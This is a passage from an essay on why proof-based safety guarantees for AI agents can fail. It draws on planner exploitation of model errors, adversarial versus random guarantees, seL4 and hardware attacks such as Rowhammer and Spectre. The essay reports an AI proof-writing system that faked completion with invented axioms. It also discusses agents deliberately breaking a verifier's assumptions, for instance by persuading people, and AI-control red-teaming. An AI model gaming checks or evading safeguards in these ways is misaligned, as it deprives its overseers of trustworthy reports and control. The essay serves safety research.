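Other recent work on learned dynamics is mixed. *Second Thoughts* (2026) takes it as known that searching many alternatives can favor prediction errors. But *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns in 30 test episodes where its planner swung up a simulated pendulum-like arm. It suggests that errors had little time to build up because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners in the same learned models and found that all of them were too optimistic by similar amounts. It found no evidence that a planner guided by gradients exploited the model more than one that sampled plans at random. The way the models estimated long-term value would have made any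 planner optimistic.

These results fit the bound on reversals, which is small for short horizons. But agents that plan only a few steps ahead can perform worse. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that imagined five steps at a time and never checked the real outcome completed its task in 23% of episodes. Checking and replanning after every step raised this to 30%. Imagining thirty steps ahead without any checks raised it to 36%, even though errors had more time to accumulate. Developers who want capable agents therefore have a reason to lengthen the horizon, even though a longer horizon makes the model's errors easier to exploit.

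### Training in the real world

Training an agent in the real world closes one gap, because the agent learns from what really happens and flawed predictions can't earn it a reward. An experiment in evolving electronic circuits shows that a second gap remains.

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment that evolved a circuit on a chip with logic cells that software can rewire. The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz signal from a 10-kilohertz one, using 100 cells and no clock. This is difficult because each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the signals change. The evolutionary algorithm began with 50 random configurations of 1,800 bits each. It loaded each one onto the real chip and measured how much the output voltage differed between the two signals. It then bred the next generation mainly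 from the configurations that did best. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked perfectly.

Thompson then worked out which parts of the circuit mattered and found that only 32 cells did. He first traced every connection that could lead to the output, which eliminated about half of the circuit. But when he fixed some of the eliminated cells at a constant value, the circuit worked less well, and in one case it failed badly. Those cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, so they must have influenced their neighbors in some other way, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

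In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a similar surprise. They were trying to evolve an oscillator, but some of their circuits produced a signal by picking up radio waves from nearby computers.

Thompson's test used no simulation, so the score accurately reflected how the circuit behaved on the chip. But engineers usually ignore stray electromagnetic effects and treat each cell as a logic gate that affects others only through its wires. Chip designers take care to make this a good approximation. A proof based on the wiring diagram would have treated the mysterious cells as irrelevant. Because the score rewarded anything that worked, evolution could exploit effects that the diagram left out. Training on the real chip made the score accurate, but it also produced a circuit outside the conditions where a verifier's model would have been valid.

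The score was also accurate only under the test conditions. The circuit worked over the range of about 10 degrees Celsius that the chip had been exposed to during evolution. When Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker. The best configuration lost about 7% of its score when moved to another part of the same chip, although another 100 generations there restored perfect performance.

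Feedback from reality helps. When Bakshi and Bose drew half of their 500 comparisons from the planner's own behavior, the drawer opened in 8 of 10 runs under hard search, compared with 11 of 20 when all the comparisons came from earlier data. The average return rose from 504 to 834. But the planner has to act on the model's errors before this feedback can correct them, which is acceptable when an error only leaves a drawer shut but not when it could cause a catastrophe.

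### When the agent's model is better than the verifier's

So far the agent has used the same model as the verifier. A more capable agent would probably have its own, better model and make fewer mistakes. A perfect model would have no errors to exploit. Dalrymple and colleagues defend their approach with a related argument. They say the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that reliably carry out complicated plans, and if such systems are possible, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too.

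This is a good reply for accidents. An agent leaves the verifier's domain of validity by accident when its own model contains the same error as the verifier's. The drawer robot pulled at the air because the learned reward gave that a high score. If the agent's goal is the one its designers intended, the plan fails by the agent's own standards, so both the agent and its developers have a reason to correct the error. Better models should then make such accidents rarer.

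In a deliberate exit, the agent makes no mistake. The household robot may correctly predict that opening the windows on a freezing day will let the house cool to 15 degrees, and open them anyway because someone has asked it to clear smoke from the kitchen. The verifier's model, in which the rate of heat loss is constant, still predicts 20 degrees. Improving the robot's model does not prevent this and may make it more likely, because a robot that understands the house better knows more ways to clear smoke and can rely on them.

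"Deliberate" here means only that the agent foresees the relevant effect. It need not know that a proof exists, let alone aim to defeat it. An agent that did aim to defeat the proof would look for plans that the verifier misjudges, which would make it an opponent in the security engineering sense. At the other extreme, Thompson's algorithm had no foresight, but it still produced a circuit that reliably used effects outside the design model. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that its Claude models had taken various unintended actions, with minimal real-world impact in the cases identified so far.

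The argument from capable AI to accurate models therefore shows only that an accurate model could exist, perhaps inside the agent, while the guarantee depends on the verifier's model. Developers might try to give the verifier the agent's model, but they would first have to extract it and show that it was correct. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behavior can be both highly accurate and interpretable. They suggest instead a model that allows each person a range of possible behaviors. Such a model is easier to inspect, but the range has to include whatever a capable agent might persuade people to do.

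## Guarantees against random failure and guarantees against an intelligent opponent

Suppose a program multiplies correctly except for one pair of numbers in a billion. If its inputs are random, it will fail about once in a billion uses. Somebody who knows a faulty pair can make it fail every time. The program is the same in both cases, so anyone giving a guarantee about it has to state where the inputs come from.

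A random guarantee assumes a fixed probability distribution *D* over the conditions that a system will meet:

P(failure) ≤ δ, with conditions drawn from *D*.

An adversarial guarantee specifies a class *C* of actions and covers every one of them:

for every action *a* in *C*, the system does not fail.

A random guarantee allows failures as long as they are rare under the distribution *D*, but an opponent who can choose the conditions will choose the ones that cause failure. An adversarial guarantee rules out failure under every distribution over *C*, so it needs no probabilities, but it gives no protection against an action outside *C*.

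### Murphy's computer and Satan's

*Programming Satan's Computer*, by the security researchers Anderson and Needham, illustrates the difference between random failure and an intelligent opponent with two computers. Murphy's computer is the ordinary kind, where things go wrong by accident. Satan's computer is a network controlled by an opponent, which gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

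One of their examples is a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to work at night, while its central computers were busy. It stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card, so that a machine could check the PIN without contacting the bank. Nothing in the encrypted PIN tied it to an account, so a thief with a card encoder was able to replace the account number on his own card with someone else's, type his own PIN and withdraw the victim's money. Random damage to a card would almost never produce another customer's account number and leave the PIN intact, so the bank would have learned little about this flaw from years of experience with worn cards.

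Very short programs can have such flaws. In 1978 Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol in which Alice and Bob prove their identities to each other in three messages. Seventeen years later, Gavin Lowe found that if Alice starts a session with a dishonest Charlie, Charlie can convince Bob that he is Alice by relaying messages between the two. Anderson and Needham compare this to playing postal chess against two grandmasters and passing each one's moves to the other. The fix was to put the parties' names in the messages.

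### Two sensors and four computers

Engineers often guard against random failure by duplicating parts. Suppose a machine has two temperature sensors and stops if either one reports overheating. Each sensor fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail once in a million uses (1/1,000 × 1/1,000).

One shielding condition here is that the sensors fail independently. If a power surge disables both sensors once in 100,000 uses, they fail together about 11 times in a million, and surges cause 10 of the 11. An engineer can measure how often surges happen and correct the estimate. But an opponent who can cause a surge can disable both sensors whenever they choose, and a third sensor on the same power supply would not help. A robot that unplugged the power supply to free a socket for a vacuum cleaner would also disable both sensors, even if it had no goal involving them.

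Byzantine fault tolerance is a stronger form of redundancy that can tolerate faulty components that behave in any way at all. It is named after a puzzle in Lamport, Shostak and Pease's *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, in which several generals must agree on a plan by messenger, but some are traitors who try to confuse the others. With oral messages, which carry no signatures, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing if and only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. Four computers can therefore tolerate one that sends false messages, and seven can tolerate two.

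Schneider (2007), in a draft textbook on computer security, gives three reasons why methods that tolerate a faulty computer, however badly it behaves, aren't enough to protect against an opponent. These methods are almost always about producing correct outputs on time, so they usually ignore secrecy and the need to prove to outsiders where an output came from. They also rely on copies, and each copy gives a thief another place to steal the data. Finally, they assume that the failure of one copy is unlikely to affect another.

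Suppose each of four computers fails independently with probability 1/1,000. The probability that two or more fail together is then about six in a million. But if all four run the same software, an attack that works on one will probably work on the rest. The guarantee holds even if faulty computers act maliciously, but only if the number of faulty computers stays within a limit, and the usual argument that it will assumes random failures. Running different software on each computer makes the limit more plausible, but costs more.

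Schneider counts any means of violating an algorithm's assumptions as an attack. If an algorithm is correct only when tasks finish on time, an attacker can defeat it by overloading the computer, without finding any error in its code.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts argued about the same distinction after the US Department of Homeland Security completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 disease agents using an event tree, a branching diagram with a probability at every branch. Experts estimated the probabilities that terrorists would choose a given target, choose a given pathogen, acquire it and so on, much as they might estimate the probability of an earthquake or a reactor failure.

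A committee of the US National Research Council objected to the Department of Homeland Security's assessment of biological threats because terrorists' choices are not random events. *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the committee's report, says the assessment made the probability of each choice independent of how much damage the attack would do. The committee advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults.

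In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five of the committee's members (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) used the attacks of September 11, 2001, to illustrate the problem. Experts would have thought it unlikely that terrorists would target the World Trade Center or use planes as weapons, and multiplying those small probabilities would have made the risk look insignificant. This example is weaker than it seems, because any one plot can be improbable while the total risk from all plots is high. A better objection to fixed probabilities is that they don't account for attackers adapting to defenses. If airports make hijacking harder, terrorists may switch to bombs.

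In 2010 Ezell and co-authors defended the probabilistic approach, calling expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that all probabilities are conditional on what the analyst currently knows, and that terrorists do not differ fundamentally from natural or engineered hazards in this respect. Their formula multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the damage it would do.

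Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied with invented examples. In one, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. Unlike an earthquake, the attacker can respond to the forecast. He learns the ranking and carries out the third attack, avoiding the top two because the defender may have prepared for them and the bottom two because they may be too hard. Whatever order the experts choose, the two attacks they rank most likely have zero probability. If the attacker instead carries out whichever attack the analysis rates most likely to succeed, the ranking is self-fulfilling, and a random one would have been just as accurate.

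Keeping the analysis secret is not enough, as another of their examples shows. An attacker can afford only one of two plans, A or B, and cares only about succeeding. Both sides know that A would succeed with probability 30% and B with probability 60%. A successful attack kills a million people if the target is undefended, 100,000 if it is heavily defended and 200,000 if it is lightly defended. The defender can protect one target heavily or both lightly. B looks like the obvious choice for the attacker, so the defender might put everything there. But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether a plan will work. Brown and Cox's numbers give these expected deaths:

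| Defense | Attacker can test neither plan | Attacker can test B | Attacker can test both |
|---|---|---|---|
| B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

An attacker who can test B has a 40% chance of finding that it will fail and switching to A, which the defender has left open. (The last column assumes that the attacker picks A if both plans would work.) A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can test doesn't know which column applies. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defense whose worst expected loss is smallest, which here means defending both targets lightly. But if the attacker can test neither plan, this choice leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than defending B.

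Past data can also mislead a defender. In a third example, attacks of type A have succeeded 46% of the time and those of type B only 11%, so the defender strengthens the defenses against A. But elite attackers made most of the A attacks, and ordinary attackers made nearly all of the B attacks. Elite attackers succeed 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, while ordinary attackers succeed 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. If the new defenses push attackers from A to B, each group will succeed about twice as often. As with the robot on the wet floor, the success rates were measured under an earlier pattern of behavior.

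Ezell answered that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that the proposed alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011) responded in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample refutes a general claim.

Ordinary probabilities would give the right answer if the analyst knew that the attacker could test B. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker may learn, but they object to probabilities that stay fixed while the attacker learns and adapts. Their examples show that such probabilities can lead to bad advice, though invented examples can't show how often this happens in real assessments.

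Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, offer an alternative in which the defender prepares, the attacker chooses an attack, and the defender then responds. It still uses probabilities for uncertainties such as whether the defender detects the attack in time. According to Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk*, they still want probabilistic analysis for estimating attackers' capabilities, targets' vulnerabilities and the consequences of attacks.

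Brown, Carlyle and Wood, in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, write a related model as an optimization problem. In simplified form, the defender picks a defense *d*, the attacker an attack *a* and the defender a response *m*, to solve

min over *d*, max over *a*, min over *m* of [damage(*d*, *a*) − reduction(*d*, *a*, *m*)].

In their numerical example, one affordable defense leaves expected damage of 10, 5 and 7 units from three possible attacks, before any response. Another leaves 6, 8 and 7. An attacker who saw the defense in place would choose the most damaging attack, which does 10 units of damage against the first defense and 8 against the second. Responding well after the attack reduces that 8 to 6.5. If experts had instead given the attacks fixed probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%, the first defense would look better, because its expected damage would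 average 6.1 units and the second's 7.5.

### An agent with no hostile aim

The attacker in this model wants to do as much damage as possible. The National Research Council's committee pointed out that if a real attacker wants something else, the defender will do better than the model predicts. Worst-case analysis is attractive for AI agents mainly because it doesn't require knowing what the agent wants. A defense that holds against an agent trying to break a proof's assumptions also holds against one that would break them only as a side effect, provided that the second agent has no abilities that the first lacks.

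Suppose an agent has 1,000 ways to do a task, and 10 of them break an assumption. An agent that picks at random breaks it 1% of the time, and a hostile one always does. For an agent that only wants to finish quickly, the rate depends on which plans are fast. If the 10 plans are no faster than the others, the rate is still about 1%. If they include the fastest plan, the agent breaks the assumption every time, as an opponent would. The selection argument gives a reason to expect this whenever the model's errors make a plan look better. Even without such errors, breaking an assumption can save time, and a violation that doesn't help with one task can help with a new one.

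The case against treating every agent as an opponent is that some violations serve no ordinary purpose. A household robot might open a window to clear smoke, but it is hard to think of a chore that would lead it to forge the thermostat's readings just as the heater jams. An agent with no hostile aim has no reason to combine several steps that are useless on their own, as a saboteur would. Worst-case analysis may therefore greatly overstate the risk of violations that need such coordination.

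Worst-case analysis can also have drawbacks. Schneider notes that algorithms with weaker assumptions often need more resources and are usually more complicated, and that some functions are impossible without certain assumptions. In the extreme case, worst-case analysis permits nothing, as with Ciliberto and colleagues' checker.

### Opponents with stated limits

Cryptographers avoid that result by limiting what the opponent can do. Anderson and Needham let Charlie control the whole network and alter messages at will, but they assume that he cannot decrypt a message without the key. An adversary model is a statement of what an opponent can do, and a guarantee must hold against any opponent who fits it. Writing one requires guessing what Charlie is able to do, but not which of those things he will try.

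That guess can still be wrong. Satellite television companies used to broadcast a signal that disabled the cards of customers who had stopped paying. Some customers replaced a chip in the decoder with one that blocked the signal. A security argument that relied on the decoder would have failed, however good the encryption was. Anderson and Needham conclude that designers must be explicit about their assumptions, including any properties of an algorithm that an attacker could use. Schneider similarly advises designers to decide which threats they face before they design defenses.

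An adversary model can also include chance. The guarantee then has the form

for every distribution *D* in a stated class, P(failure) ≤ δ.

This is a random guarantee if the class contains one distribution, and in effect an adversarial one if the class contains every distribution over the actions in *C* and δ is zero. Dalrymple and colleagues define a world model as mapping each state and action to a set of probability distributions, which allows both extremes and everything between them. The modeler can use a single distribution for a worn bearing and a large set for a person the agent might influence.

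Some analysts prefer to predict the opponent's choices. *Defender‐Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism* (2016) uses a conditional probability distribution over attackers' decisions, based on what the defender knows about their motives and abilities, instead of assuming that they maximize their expected utility. *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025) has the defender work out what an attacker is likely to do. It drops the usual assumption that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, and it allows for attackers who are not perfectly rational. Such methods can avoid some of the burden of preparing for the worst, but only if the predictions are good. For an AI agent, the defender would have to predict how the agent will respond to its safeguards.

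Recent work on AI agents includes both strict and limited versions of the worst case. Ciliberto and colleagues' theorem treats the agent as an opponent at the approved interface and assumes it has no other access to the world, which is the kind of limit that cryptography places on an opponent. In the field of AI control, testers play the part of a model trying to defeat its safeguards, whether or not anyone believes the real model has that aim. Researchers there disagree about how strong the imagined opponent should be. Giving it the best attacks people can devise is safer, while restricting it to abilities the real model has shown makes the safeguards less demanding.

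Limits based on demonstrated ability go out of date. Schneider warns that a vulnerability nobody can exploit today may be exploitable later, because attackers keep developing new methods. The claim that an agent cannot talk an employee into revealing a password might be true of one model and false of its successor, even if the office and the safeguards stay the same.

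## Verified software and the hardware beneath it

An operating system's kernel is the part with unrestricted control of the computer. It enforces the limits on what every other program may do, so an error in the kernel can undermine all of those limits. Researchers have proved that the code of one kernel, seL4, follows its specification whatever other programs do. This guarantee is adversarial, meaning that even a program designed to break it can succeed only by violating one of the proof's assumptions. Several well-known attacks target assumptions of this kind.

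### What the seL4 proof covers

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the original proof, which connects three versions of the kernel. An abstract specification defines what each operation does but not how. For example, it lets the kernel run any program that is ready. An executable specification adds the method, in this case a search through queues in order of priority. The third is the C code itself, about 8,700 lines.

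Each more detailed version refines the one above it. This means that if a state *s* of the detailed version corresponds to a state σ of the more abstract version, and the detailed version can move from *s* to *s*′, then the more abstract version must be able to move from σ to some σ′ that corresponds to *s*′. The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract specification. The C code therefore refines the abstract specification too, so the abstract specification is a sound overapproximation of the code.

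The model lets user programs change the memory they control in any way, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. No request from a program, however malformed, can crash the kernel or trap it in an endless loop. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including work on general tools. It uncovered 144 defects in the C code. By March 2026 the proofs had grown to well over a million lines, according to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026). They now extend to the machine code on some processors, so users of those versions no longer have to trust the compiler.

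*What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs of the seL4 kernel take for granted. They assume that a few hundred lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware works as the formal model predicts. They also assume that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel, so the driver for such a device needs its own proof or a verified component to check its requests. The proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can travel. The developers say this is false, so the result holds only for the channels in the model.

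The seL4 project reports no functional defects in verified code since it completed the proof in 2009. Over the same period, its developers found small defects in every class of unverified code that the verified versions depend on. This is good evidence that the proof works and that its assumptions are the right place to look for defects.

### Rowhammer

In the seL4 model, memory is a function from addresses to bytes, and reading one byte does not change the others. A real memory chip stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks away, so the computer refreshes each row of cells many times a second. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) showed that repeatedly reading the same address can corrupt data in nearby rows, an effect that became known as Rowhammer. *RowHammer* (2016) reports that it affected 110 of the 129 memory modules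 tested, including all those from 2012 and 2013.

A program can use this to alter data it has no permission to touch. The proof contains no error, but the hardware no longer works as the model predicts, and Heiser says that in this case "all bets are off".

A program that can do this is an interferer in the sense defined earlier. The model represents every read, but not the effect of many rapid reads on neighboring memory cells. The program does not need to tamper with the machine, because each read is ordinary and permitted. Most programs have no reason to read memory in this pattern, so years of reliable service would not have revealed how easily one could.

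Manufacturers responded with circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh the neighboring rows early, but attackers found ways around them, including on some newer DDR5 memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) then demonstrated the effect on a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. Nvidia, which makes these processors, recommended turning on error correction, which can repair one flipped bit in a small block of memory and detect two, but may miss three.

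The protection was adequate while flips were rare. The first attack produced about 16 flips per gigabyte, which contains roughly 67 million blocks of 16 bytes. If the flips land at random, the chance that any two share a block is about 2 in a million. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) reported about 377,000 flips per gigabyte on the most vulnerable of four Nvidia cards. At that rate, random placement would put two flips in about 1,000 blocks per gigabyte. The researchers found 306 such blocks in the quarter of a gigabyte they tested, close to the 265 expected from random placement.

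With error correction on, another of the cards had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and Lin and colleagues still took control of the system. Error correction works well against cosmic rays because they flip few bits. Its reliability depends on a low error rate, which a program can raise.

### Spectre and Meltdown

When a program reaches a branch and the processor doesn't yet know which path it will take, the processor saves time by guessing a path and executing it. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results. The instruction set, the manufacturer's description of what each instruction does to the machine's registers and memory, leaves out this discarded work.

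*Spectre Attacks* (2018) showed that instructions a processor runs and then discards can leak secrets. *SoK* (2021) explains that the processor erases the effects a programmer can see, but not the changes to its cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. The cache's contents affect how long later operations take, so someone who times those operations can infer what the discarded instructions read. Meltdown, a related attack, let a program read the kernel's memory because some processors briefly used data before enforcing the rule against reading it.

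Suppose a proof shows that a program never reads past the end of a list. The proof holds for every state in the instruction-set model, but the processor may still read past the end when it runs instructions speculatively, before determining whether they are needed. *Penetrating Shields* (2023) describes attackers using speculative execution to run parts of a program that should be unreachable.

The failed assumption was that the model included every channel for information. Instruction sets deliberately leave out timing so that manufacturers can build faster chips that run the same programs. This omission doesn't affect a proof that a program computes the right answer, but it does weaken a proof that the program keeps a secret, because timing can reveal the secret. Asked about these flaws on the seL4 mailing list (2020), Heiser replied that verification "has to assume sane behaviour of the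 hardware".

The channel had been in every affected processor since it was made, so the attackers only had to find it, whereas a Rowhammer attack has to make the assumption false.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

Models of software can have similar gaps. WPA2 is a widely used protocol for encrypting Wi-Fi traffic. A laptop and a router first exchange four messages, called a handshake, from which both derive a new key. Each then installs the key, meaning it starts encrypting with it. The encryption also uses a counter, and it is secure only if no counter value is used twice with the same key.

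*Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) recounts that researchers published proof sketches in 2005 showing that the handshake keeps the key secret, and that separate work had proved the encryption secure. But in 2017 Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found that an attacker who interfered with the handshake could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. This reset the counter used in encryption, and the repeated values let the attacker decrypt messages.

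The attacker never learned the key, so the theorem about the handshake was still true. The theorem about encryption was also true, but it assumed that counter values would not repeat. Neither proof established that assumption, because the model of the handshake left out key installation.

Repairing the protocol was difficult without a better model. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed a fix, and the IEEE, which maintains the standard, adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the two researchers bypassed both fixes. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, then built the first model detailed enough to show the attacks. They included key installation and a power-saving mode that seems unrelated to security. They also dropped the usual assumption of perfect cryptography, so the modeled attacker could exploit repeated counter values. They proved that certain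 later fixes keep the keys secret and prevent every attack possible in the model. The proof covers the protocol's design, so a particular router's software could still implement it badly.

### False proofs, wrong statements and broken assumptions

As far as anyone knows, the proofs in all of these cases were sound. Verified software can also fail because a supposed proof doesn't establish its theorem, or because the theorem isn't the one users need.

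AI systems that write proofs have produced false ones. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system whose early version reported finishing 97.1% of the work on one library. An audit found that 11 of its "proofs" rested on axioms it had invented, and that 5 more broke other parts of the library. The early version's rules against cheating were only instructions in the prompt, but the later version enforces them with mechanical checks. The selection argument would lead us to expect such cheating.

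*Pre-QED* (2026) gives an example of a valid proof of the wrong statement. A small library reads data in pieces, and its developers test it with a program that opens the data, reads one piece and closes it. A machine-checked proof shows that this test program does not crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. But the library limits each read to the total length of the data instead of the length that remains. If the data is 100 bytes long and each read requests 64, the first read is fine and the second runs 28 bytes past the end. The proof does not rule out this error because it covers only programs that read once.

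Even seL4 has such a gap. Nobody has yet proved that its abstract specification matches what a developer would expect from reading the reference manual, as Sison (2026) points out in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*. Work on that proof is under way.

All three kinds of failure came up in a 2026 dispute about cryptographic libraries. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reported thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order error that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. They included a wrong constant, a false proof about converting data to bytes, and a wrong definition of multiplication that undermined other proofs.

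Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen, which develops libcrux, had given a more favorable account in February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, and that faults usually appear in the unverified parts around it. He also acknowledged that developers of an older library, HACL\*, had twice found errors in its specifications. Kobeissi's four cases, in the June version of the paper, contradict the claim about verified code if specifications and proofs count as part of it. But the two agree that most faults are in the unverified parts. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified library, which did more to document what its proofs covered.

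The proofs were still of some use. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports a bug that gave wrong output only when a program requested the output in several pieces. Verification exposed the bug, although the library's developers also found it by testing.

The distinction between these failures matters for a capable agent because they happen at different times. A false proof or a wrong specification is wrong before the system starts, and a careful reviewer may find it. But the assumption that memory keeps its contents can be true when the reviewer checks it and false an hour later because of something a program did in the meantime.

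### Bringing the hardware into the model

One reply is to enlarge the model. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, proposed contracts that divide the responsibility for preventing leaks between programmers and chip makers. In simplified form, take a program *p* and two runs that differ only in their secrets, *x* and *y*. The contract requires that

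if software(*p*, *x*) = software(*p*, *y*), then hardware(*p*, *x*) = hardware(*p*, *y*).

Here "software" means what the contract treats as visible in a simple model of the program's execution, such as the addresses it uses, and "hardware" means what an attacker can observe on the real processor. The programmer proves that two runs of the program look the same in the model, and the chip maker has to ensure that they then also look the same to the attacker. In one common version, the programmer must never use a secret as a memory address or in an operation whose duration depends on the secret.

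A contract like this closes the gap that Spectre exposed, if the processor satisfies it. However, someone still has to define what an attacker can observe. If the definition includes the cache but not the chip's power consumption, the guarantee does not apply to an attacker who can measure it.

The seL4 researchers are trying something similar for timing. Their approach, which Sison describes, requires the kernel to deal with every part of the processor that could carry information from one program to another. It must either give each program its own share of that part, or clear it before switching programs and wait until a fixed time has passed. *Towards Provable Timing-Channel Prevention* (Heiser, Murray and Klein, 2020) found that existing hardware didn't fully support this. Some Intel-compatible and Arm processors had no way to clear certain parts, so no kernel could have stopped information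 leaking through them. The group now uses an experimental processor with the missing features, and its proofs rely entirely on a contract that the hardware must satisfy.

Enlarging a model can also take a lot of work. The original plan was to add a record of which addresses the kernel touches, but many existing proofs depended on certain operations changing nothing. In *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) counted more than 685 breakages that remained after the group had fixed some. The work was still in progress in September 2026.

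### Verifying the hardware

If a proof assumes that the processor obeys a contract, the next step is to prove that it does. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) presents a way to check a processor's design, written as a description of its registers and the logic between them, against contracts like those above. This check can catch a design that leaks information through speculative execution before anyone manufactures it.

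Verifying the hardware would not have caught Rowhammer, because the logical design treats memory cells as separate and the disturbance comes from electrical effects between them. In *RowHammer*, Mutlu and Kim call it perhaps the first case of a circuit-level fault causing a widespread security problem. Thompson's evolved circuit similarly used physical effects that its wiring diagram left out. Hardware verification therefore replaces the assumption that the processor follows its instruction set with the assumption that the chip follows its logical design.

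Relying on a lower-level assumption is still progress if fewer agents can break it. Any program can read memory, but a program that can only run instructions cannot point a source of radiation at the chip. The seL4 developers accept that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and that people must check them by other means. Whether a lower-level assumption is safer depends on what a particular agent can affect. Rowhammer, in which a program flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby rows, shows that ordinary software can sometimes break assumptions about hardware.

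### Proofs against physical attackers

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, takes this argument further. He argues that software proofs are enough if an adversary can attack only through the digital channels the designers intended. Otherwise, designers need a model of the physical device and a proof that it stays secure against a stated class of physical attacks, which goes beyond common practice today.

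Rowhammer can illustrate what such a proof might look like. Suppose physicists establish that a bit can flip only after the two rows next to it have received at least 10,000 accesses in total since its last refresh. A memory chip could count the accesses to each row (newer memory standards include counters for this) and refresh the neighbors whenever a count reaches 4,000. The two rows next to any bit would then receive at most 8,000 accesses in total between its refreshes, so no pattern of reads could flip it. The proof would cover every program, including ones that use patterns nobody has thought of, which is a great improvement on blocking known attacks one at a time.

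The argument would now depend on assumptions about physics. The threshold of 10,000 has to hold for every chip, at every temperature and age the guarantee covers, and more distant rows must have no effect. *GPUHammer* notes that the threshold has been falling in ordinary computer memory, so a figure measured on one generation of chips may be wrong for the next.

Omohundro's proposal closes the gap for attacks inside the stated class if the physical model is right, but designers may define the class too narrowly. For example, they might assume that an AI agent running on the protected machine can only send instructions to the processor, when an agent that can also send email might persuade a technician to open the case.

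## Why an inventive agent's moves cannot be listed in advance

Designers cannot replace the open-ended hedge "provided that nothing interferes" with a complete list of what might interfere. They can add each possibility they think of to the model, such as an agent talking a technician into opening the case. But a complete list would also have to include methods that nobody has invented yet, and a capable agent might be the first to invent them.

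An agent that can only send messages of 1,000 characters, chosen from 100 symbols, has exactly 100¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages. That set is easy to describe, but nobody can list everything the messages might cause once people and machines respond to them.

### Popper on the growth of knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked theories that claim to predict the course of history scientifically, which he called historicism. Marxism was one of his main targets. His summary of the argument has five steps, which McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, examines in turn:

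1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore the basic aim of historicism is mistaken.

McDonough illustrates the move to step 3 with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because population was growing and resources were finite. Malthus could not have accounted for what people later learned about farming and population control.

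Popper defended the second premise by arguing that if knowledge grows, we can't know today what we will know only tomorrow. He admitted that this was not a proof, but said he had one elsewhere. A blog post, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes the proof's conclusion that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. For example, a machine that needs an hour to calculate an answer can't use that calculation to learn the answer after 50 minutes.

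Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's second premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then nobody has any of it now, but this doesn't show that there will be any. The objection is logically right but makes little practical difference, since the article itself expects unforeseen discoveries to affect history. Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, defends Popper against some critics but finds that his argument rests on a weak form of historicism, because the claim that knowledge will keep growing is itself a prediction about history.

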